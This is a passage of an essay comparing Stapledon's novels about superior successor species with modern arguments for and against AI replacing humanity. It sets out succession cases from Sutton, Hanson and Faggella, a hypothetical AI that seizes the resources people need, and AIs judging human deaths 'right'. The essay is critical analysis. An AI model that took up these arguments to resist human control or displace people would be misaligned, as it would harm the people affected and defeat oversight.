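Some highly developed worlds know how to defeat the invaders but refuse desperate appeals to fight, because reorganizing themselves for war would destroy the best in them more surely than the enemy could. When the invaders reach one of these worlds, it welcomes them and then secretly breaks up the invaders' shared mind by telepathic hypnosis, leaving confused individuals who never recover and eventually die out. After several such defeats, the mad worlds begin attacking from a distance by exploding their opponents'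 suns. Three systems of worlds, all nobler than their attackers, meet this end joyfully and without resisting. Their people believe that "it is better to be destroyed than to triumph in slaying the spirit".

The narrator deeply admires the worlds that accept destruction rather than become killers, and the Fifth Men look shabby next to them. But these worlds were also deciding for the peoples who had begged them for help. Their deaths don't stop the empire, which would have won the galaxy if a still more advanced race, the Symbiotics, had not intervened. The dying worlds also don't think that anything better is replacing them, so they aren't stepping aside for a worthy successor.

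*Odd John*, published two years before *Star Maker*, depicts both killing and self-sacrifice. John, a mutant far more intelligent than ordinary people, founds a colony of his own kind on a Pacific island, and the colonists cause the deaths of the islanders already living there. He tells the narrator, an ordinary man devoted to him, that they would wipe out humanity if they could. When the great powers close in, the colonists destroy their island and themselves. Despite John's intelligence, his treatment of the islanders would fail the 1948 test because he makes no attempt at community with them.

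### Living under superiors

A better species might also let humans live on under its care. But in the 1948 discussion, Stapledon said that humanity would be finished if a superior race kept it in a reservation, because people "would lose the will to live". So he didn't think that survival was enough, or that kind treatment would necessarily save us.

The Symbiotics in *Star Maker* avoid this danger by hiding. They travel among less developed worlds and mine the planets nearby, but carefully conceal this from the inhabitants, "lest they should lose their independence of mind". At a crisis they may secretly send telepathic encouragement. They reveal themselves only when a people has built its own utopia and can greet the news with joy. They keep worlds that are incapable of progress as we keep wild animals in national parks, without the inhabitants suspecting. These peoples live in the kind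 of reservation that Stapledon feared, and they keep their will to live because they don't know it. Whether the Symbiotics are respecting them or only keeping them like well-tended zoo animals depends on whether the secrecy is for their good. For the worlds incapable of progress, it seems to be mostly for the Symbiotics' scientific interest.

Replacement is gentler among the Symbiotics' own worlds. When younger races outstrip an older one, the older world can carry on in a backwater, "tolerated, loved, studied", or it can choose to die and give up its material for new projects. This is the nearest Stapledon comes in that novel to a good replacement. The successors are better and do not force anybody out, and the old world makes its own decision, although the others may well hope it will choose to die.

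### Would better minds share our values?

Stapledon was this relaxed about alien successors partly because he believed that sufficiently developed minds will come to hold the same basic values (value convergence). In the 1948 lecture he said it was nonsense to suppose that beings at or above the human level "might permanently seek quite different values". He thought the nature of an awakened mind implies the ideal of the spirit. He had written in the preface to *Last and First Men* that many of our most cherished ideals would seem "puerile to more developed minds". The two statements are consistent if he thought that particular ideals would change while awareness, love and creation stayed good.

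His argument for convergence is weak. He begins from the fact that we trust ourselves more when we are wide awake than when we are half asleep, because we then see more accurately and our plans work better. He thinks spiritual experience is a further degree of waking. But the Great Brains perceive accurately and plan successfully without love. He also allows an exception for "perversion or obsession by minor ends", but if every brilliant mind with other goals counts as perverted, nothing could show that the claim is false.

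The word "permanently" helps him a little, since the Great Brains eventually recognize that they have missed something, but only after killing nearly everyone who could have told them. The mad worlds never see it for themselves, and their narrator thinks appealing to them is as useless as appealing to the brain-cells of a maniac. As a novelist, Stapledon was better at imagining minds that don't converge than he was, as a lecturer, at explaining why they must. His note about the Martians is the safer guide, because there he would put them first only if they "prove better".

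### Lewis's charge

C. S. Lewis thought the whole outlook was wicked. In a December 1938 letter to Roger Lancelyn Green, which appears in A Pilgrim in Narnia's *C.S. Lewis' 1st SciFi Fan Letters* (2019), he said that *Last and First Men* and an essay in Haldane's *Possible Worlds and Other Essays* (1927) had spurred him to write his novel *Out of the Silent Planet*. Both seemed to him to take space travel seriously and to have "the desperately immoral outlook" that he was trying to pillory in his villain, Weston.

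Weston is a physicist who kidnaps a philologist, takes him to Mars and plans to colonise it for humanity, whatever happens to the Martians. He defends himself in a speech to the planet's ruling angel. He believes humanity must spread from world to world for ever, and he doesn't care what shape or mind humanity's descendants have. The angel points out that he therefore loves only humanity's line of descent.

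Lewis's criticism is quite fair to the Fifth Men on Venus, and a reader could easily finish *Last and First Men* thinking that its author approved of what they did. The narrator is too ready to find something uplifting in the slaughter. Lewis was also right that the book often treats the continuation of "man" as a goal that needs no defence. But the same narrator says the Venerians were murdered, and Stapledon's own position is almost the reverse of Weston's. He would put better beings first, where Weston would sacrifice them to keep the human line going. He also counted a surviving humanity of robots as a failure.

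Lewis later specified that he had been attacking the belief that the highest moral aim is to perpetuate our own species, even if it loses the pity, happiness and freedom for which we value it. He admitted that he might not find anyone stating this belief outright, but thought he could feel it coming in Stapledon, among others. He wrote this in an unfinished reply to Haldane, which, according to Lewisiana, first appeared in 1966, after both men had died. The description fits neither the lecture nor the note about Martians. A better objection would be that a person who serves "the spirit" might sacrifice actual people to it, as the more elated of the Fifth Men seem to. Stapledon partly answers this objection by insisting on respect for other persons, although he still imagined very noble characters who kill.

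Haldane had attacked Lewis's novels in *Auld Hornie, F.R.S* (1946), but he wasn't answering the private letter, and he doesn't defend Stapledon's ethics. He mentions Stapledon only to say that he was "much more scrupulous" than Wells about getting the science right. His main complaint is that Lewis had attacked "my species" by crediting human goodness to God and human evil to the Devil. Haldane thought that people produce both themselves, and that each generation creates new possibilities for good and evil. This gives some support to Stapledon's hope that later minds could be morally better than we are, though it also implies that they could be worse. It doesn't show that it would be right for them to replace us, and Haldane is more warmly loyal to his species than Stapledon is.

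The critic Patrick Parrinder (2012) questions whether Stapledon imagined humanity being replaced at all. *The Earth is My Footstool* argues that neither the superhumans of *Last and First Men* nor the aliens of *Star Maker* are beyond human comprehension, and that "the post-human, properly understood, is the already human". The Last Men lend this view a lot of support. They share a group mind, but they also potter in their gardens, make fun of one another's foibles and try to wangle holidays. We can easily be generous about such successors because they have kept so much of what we like about ourselves. The narrator says that much of the later species' culture is beyond us, but he asks us to take that on trust. The truly alien creatures are the Venerians, whom nobody in the book ever understands. Stapledon's test doesn't help with them, because we can't judge whether a creature's feelings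 are fitting unless we know what it feels, and the Fifth Men killed the Venerians without knowing that.

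## How does his view compare with arguments for and against AI successors?

Supporters and opponents of AI succession, in which artificial intelligence would replace humanity as the main shaper of the future, now disagree about several things that Stapledon spent twenty years thinking about. He did not write about computers replacing humanity. He died in 1950, two years after the first stored-program computer ran, and the Great Brains, the nearest thing to an artificial intelligence in his novels, are made of living tissue.

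### Stapledon in the history of extinction

Historians of ideas have mostly been interested in Stapledon as one of the writers who helped people imagine that humanity could die out. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) place *Last and First Men*, along with novels by Mary Shelley and Wells, in the prehistory of existential risk studies, the field that studies threats to humanity's survival. They miscount the book's human species as eight. Pisarski (2021) groups Stapledon with Haldane and the later novelists Stephen Baxter and Adrian Tchaikovsky as writers about evolution in the far future.

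According to *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, Hear This Idea's summary of an interview with the historian, Western thinkers for most of history assumed that value was indestructible. On that assumption, human extinction is no great loss, because the universe will always contain as much good as before. The modern view is that value is fragile and depends partly on what we do. Stapledon's view combines parts of both, since his doctrine of eternal being protects past value for ever but does nothing to protect future value.

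Moynihan also distinguishes extinction, which just happens while the universe carries on, from a religious apocalypse, which has a meaning and comes like the curtain at the end of a play. The Last Men's end is an extinction because an astronomical accident causes it, but they insist on viewing it as a play.

This section compares Stapledon's texts with more recent ones that argue about AI successors. The writers themselves do not make these comparisons.

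### The case for AI successors

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec gave the idea its best-known image by describing robots as humanity's offspring, who would inherit our culture instead of our genes. He expected them to surpass us, and he thought we could be pleased about it, as parents usually are when their children do better than they did.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who received the Turing Award in 2025, goes further and thinks succession is inevitable. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a four-step argument. First, no government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people don't agree about how to run the world. Second, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works. Third, they won't stop at the human level. Fourth, the most intelligent things around will gain resources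 and power over time. Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI or to AI-augmented humans.

The weakest step is the first, because people can agree on one limit without agreeing on how to run the world. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, though they agreed about little else. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the AI company OpenAI, proposed such a limit in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for restricting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It is only a proposal so far, and Sutton may be right about its chances.

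Sutton accepts that an inevitable succession could still go badly, and he has separate reasons for welcoming it. He says we make children without understanding how their minds work, whereas we design AIs, which will go on to design others. He ranks this change with the appearance of stars and of life as one of the great stages of the universe, and thinks we should be proud of starting it. He also says it is "our choice" whether we see AIs as our offspring. Patel replied that the Nazis were human too, and that kinship wouldn't make anyone comfortable about handing power to a future generation of them, which seems right. Patel also described AIs as "entities we don't fully understand". This is a fair objection to Sutton's point about design, because developers train today's models rather than build them part by part.

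The economist Robin Hanson takes the family metaphor literally. In a passage quoted in *The penalty of Adams* (Ćirković, 2026), he says that AIs are "literally our descendants" and that fighting them because they are strange would be "a huge evolutionary mistake". But natural selection favours organisms that pass on their genes, and AIs carry none of ours. Even if they did, that would not show that they were good, since natural selection has also favoured many parasites.

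Daniel Faggella, who hosts a podcast about what should come after humanity, wants people to build a "worthy successor" with more capability, intelligence, power to survive and moral value than all of humanity. The philosopher Émile Torres quotes Faggella's test for such a successor in *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* (Truthdig, April 2025), which is that "you would gladly prefer that it (not humanity) control the government". In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) says he once held a similar view but now rejects it. He describes Faggella as believing that we have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

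### Is loyalty to one's species a prejudice?

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recalls Google co-founder Larry Page accusing Elon Musk of speciesism for treating silicon-based life as inferior to carbon-based life. Musk now sounds more like Page. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took this to mean that machines should replace us, though the post doesn't say what should happen to humans afterwards.

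The word "speciesism" comes from animal ethics, where it means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. Stapledon would have accepted the principle, since he was loyal to man only as the best thing he knew. But the principle isn't enough to support Page's argument. Someone who rejects speciesism would give a digital mind's interests, if it has any, the same weight as a person's. They would still have to count the interests of billions of living people, most of whom would like to stay alive and have some say in what happens to them.

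Sutton warns against the "feeling of entitlement" that comes from having been here first, and invites us to take "the point of view of the universe". This resembles Stapledon's view, but Stapledon thought that no human being was in a position to speak for the universe. He also expected detachment to strengthen people's will to serve humanity, whereas Sutton recommends working on our own local goals and calls it "kind of aggressive" to insist on how the future should go.

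Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for warning that superintelligent AI will probably kill everyone, is the modern writer closest to Stapledon on this question. Torres quotes him as saying "it's not that I'm concerned about being replaced by a better organism" and explaining that he worries the organism won't be better. He has also said that he would sacrifice humanity if this were the only reliable way to get superintelligences who care about each other and have fun, though he doesn't think we face that choice. Stapledon's remark about putting better Martians first is milder, because he never said he would sacrifice anyone to get them.

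Torres finds Yudkowsky's attitude alarming and counts it as pro-extinction. This groups him with Sutton, even though Yudkowsky wants to stop the AI projects that Sutton wants to celebrate. But Torres has a point about the underlying habit of ranking. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) compares the wish for digital successors with twentieth-century eugenics, which favoured certain groups within the human species. The comparison fits Stapledon even better than it fits Sutton, because so many of Stapledon's species breed their own replacements. We don't think a gifted family may take over the house of a less gifted one, and Stapledon never explains why species should be different.

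### Will more capable minds have good values?

Tegmark summarizes Page's position as the view that the outcome is "almost certain to be good" if we let digital minds be free, a summary Truthdig quotes as Page's own words. That confidence depends on something like value convergence, which Stapledon defended in 1948. Sutton can't easily share that belief. When Patel suggested giving AIs prosocial values, Sutton asked, "Are there universal values that we can all agree on?" He expects AIs, like children, to develop values that seem strange to their parents. In the preface to *Last and First Men*, Stapledon also wanted to "mould our hearts to entertain new values", but he believed the fundamental values would remain.

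The best-known argument against this confidence is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2012 and developed in *Superintelligence* (2014). He uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. A system that can work out which actions lead to which results can use that knowledge to pursue almost any goal, including filling the universe with paperclips. The thesis is a claim about what is possible, so developers might still succeed in training an AI to have good values, but they can't count on capability alone to produce them.

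Some philosophers reply that a mind clever enough to discover moral truths would be moved by them. Stapledon's version depends on his concept of an awakened mind, which already includes feeling and appreciation. He and Bostrom could therefore both be right, since awakened minds may converge even if a brilliant planner need not be awake. But Stapledon's theory offers little comfort about AI, because it gives us no way to tell whether a particular machine is awake or merely very capable.

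An essay from the research organisation Forethought makes a more careful case for handing the future to AIs, on condition that they pursue the good. It concedes that the result might look alien to us, but argues that human values will change enormously over long periods anyway. It also argues that the future is likely to fall far short of its potential if we don't hand over, so handing over only has to do better than that. These are reasonable answers to somebody who dislikes strangeness, and Stapledon would have liked them, but they don't help with the hard part, which is making sure the AIs pursue the good.

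### Must a successor be conscious?

Bostrom also imagined a future of astonishing wealth and technology in which machines trade, invent and build but nobody is conscious. He called it "a Disneyland without children" and thought it would be a terrible waste. Stapledon never considered this possibility, because every mind in his novels has some kind of inner life, but he would presumably have agreed with Bostrom. The Last Men live to know and admire the cosmos, and an unconscious machine can't admire anything.

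Faggella agrees that consciousness matters, and may think it matters most. In a Facebook post that Torres quotes, he wrote that "whatever carries the most sentience SHOULD be the one running the show". His podcast interview with the cosmologist Martin Rees is titled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside", although the title is only a rough guide to what Rees believes. Sutton doesn't mention consciousness in his four steps or his reasons for pride.

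It is strange to treat consciousness as enough to make a good successor, since a torturer is conscious too. In a 2018 essay, *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano distinguished whether we should care about an AI's welfare from whether we should be glad to leave it the universe. He thought some AIs that didn't share our aims might still make good successors, for example if they would have treated us well had our positions been reversed, but he did not think we could assume this. Stapledon makes the same distinction less explicitly, because he regards the Great Brains as a disaster even though they are conscious.

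### Does it matter how the replacement happens?

Moravec, Hanson and Sutton all rely on the idea that AIs would inherit from us. Stapledon cares much less about ancestry, since the Martians he was prepared to put ahead of humanity would have no connection with it. He would also have been unimpressed by AIs that killed the humans who made them.

Sutton's position on killing is unclear. He told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". But Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a Wall Street Journal essay in which David A. Price asks him whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity. Sutton replied, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA," which doesn't answer the question about killing people. In the same essay he compares AIs to children and asks whether any parent would want a button to turn a child off. Most parents wouldn't,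 but the comparison leaves out the risk that AIs could exterminate humanity.

His wish for voluntary change is also hard to reconcile with the first step of his argument. If no institution can speak for humanity, none can agree to succession on its behalf. Billions of individuals would have to consent separately, and many would refuse. The old worlds of Stapledon's Symbiotics can choose to die because each is united enough to make a choice.

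Ćirković thinks much of this worry is unnecessary because new forms of life don't have to wipe out the old ones. Bacteria flourished after more complex cells evolved, and birds and lizards did well enough in the age of mammals. But these examples are selective, and someone worried about AI might think of the Neanderthals. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that coexistence is implausible because posthumans would have no reason to keep us around "if we're useless and in the way". They direct this argument at people who want to merge with machines as well as those who want AIs to displace us. Stapledon hoped for coexistence in his commonwealth of worlds, but apart from the Symbiotics, his novels mostly fit Torres's argument.

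Forethought suggests a deal in which present human values would govern the region of space around us, while AIs would use distant regions for whatever is most valuable. This is the closest modern equivalent of Stapledon's commonwealth, although his worlds were supposed to understand and enrich one another, and this deal could work even if the parties ignored each other.

Humanity might also survive but lose control. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) defines "handoverism" as the belief that humanity should hand control to an all-powerful AI. Williams reports that Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has rejected the idea, but argues that it is still a fair reading of what Amodei has written. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an AI developer who expects a benevolent machine to rule us permanently and considers this much better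 than everyone dying. Teslo objects that such futures leave little room for people to govern themselves.

Stapledon had a similar worry about humans in a reservation, and his Third Men lost control to the Great Brains in much this way. OpenAI's leaders go further than Stapledon, who valued human independence but never said that humans must always be in charge. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its own future, and that they warn that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond our control.

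### A scientist with no feelings

Suppose a company builds an AI far better at science than any human. It settles the open questions of physics, builds telescopes the size of planets and spreads to other stars to learn more. It has no conscious experience, so its discoveries never delight or puzzle it. It also has no concern for others, and gradually takes the land and energy that people need to live.

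This AI fails Stapledon's test. It stores accurate information about the universe but isn't aware of anything, and it can't have fitting feelings because it has no feelings. It does make new things, so it might barely pass on creative action, though nobody would be left to appreciate them. Its copies may co-operate perfectly, but they don't form a community because they have no insight into one another as persons. Even the Great Brains did better, because they wanted to understand the universe and felt it when they failed.

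Bostrom, Faggella and Yudkowsky would reject the AI too, but some arguments for succession would not rule it out. Sutton's four steps imply its rise, and his reasons for pride all apply to it, since it is a designed intelligence that can design others. He could object that nobody agreed to the takeover, but that objection concerns how the AI gained power, not what it is. Hanson argues that we should favour our descendants even if they differ greatly from us, as this AI does. Musk's condition for success, taken literally, is only that superintelligence reaches the stars. All three men might find the AI repugnant, but they would need a further reason to reject it.

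The same AI might instead have experience, and feel more rapture at each discovery than all of humanity has ever felt, but still care about nobody else. By the standard in Faggella's Facebook post, this AI should be in charge, although his fuller definition also requires moral value, and he could say that the AI has too little of it. Somebody who judges the future only by its total happiness would have to welcome the AI. Stapledon would not, because it is much like the first Great Brain, only happier. On Christiano's distinction, the AI's happiness would matter and destroying it might be a loss, but that wouldn't make it fit to inherit the universe.

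In the final case, the successors are many distinct AIs that have sympathy, meaning that they understand and value one another and us. If Stapledon could be convinced that this sympathy was real, he would probably judge them better than man and put them first. They would also meet Yudkowsky's requirements for a successor. OpenAI's leaders would still refuse to give up human control, and Torres would still object if humanity died out.

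If AIs cared about us, much of the quarrel would disappear in practice, because they would be reluctant to kill us or rule us against our will. People would still disagree about what the AIs should do if resources ran short. The energy that keeps one human alive might support a thousand happier digital minds, and AIs who loved both might decide, as the Fifth Men did about the Venerians, that killing was terrible but right. Someone who believes that people have a right to their own lives, regardless of how they compare with others, can say that the AIs would be wrong. Stapledon could appeal to respect for other persons, but he never said how much that respect forbids.
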